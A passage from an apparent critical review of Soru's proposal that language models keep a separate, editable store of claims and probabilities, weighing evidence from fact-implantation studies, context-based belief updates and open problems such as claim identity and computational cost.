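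The second premise is the weakest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out, against the skeptics, that knowing a model learned by predicting text doesn't tell us what it stores. Implanted facts affected computer code and numerical estimates that didn't repeat the wording of the claim. Similar wording probably doesn't explain all these effects, even if the training documents described some of them. Soru allows that the weights may already contain fragments of the structure he wants, and says this would strengthen the case for building it openly. It might, because people could inspect and correct an open store more easily. But their presence would also weaken his claim that language models need one.

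He also doesn't separate the two ways a model's beliefs can change. It is hard to change one fact in the weights, but a single message can change what a model treats as true for the rest of a conversation, even in tasks that don't mention the change. If a program keeps current timetables in a file and puts the relevant one into the model's context, someone can update a train time by editing one line. No one has to retrain the model when the railway changes its schedule, though the model may still accept the old time if a user insists on it.

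Storing claims separately has drawbacks too. Someone has to decide when two sentences express the same claim, and exact calculation with many connected probabilities can take impossibly long. Soru lists both as open problems. His paper contains no experiments, but he says he would be proved wrong by a language model that, without such a store, gave a claim the same probability however it was worded or translated, and applied it consistently to every case it covers. People don't meet this standard, as their changing guesses about airports show, but they can still be good at planning and science. So a system can do a great deal without perfectly coherent beliefs. To find out how much more it could do with them, researchers would have to give the same model the same forecasting problems with and without a separate store of claims.
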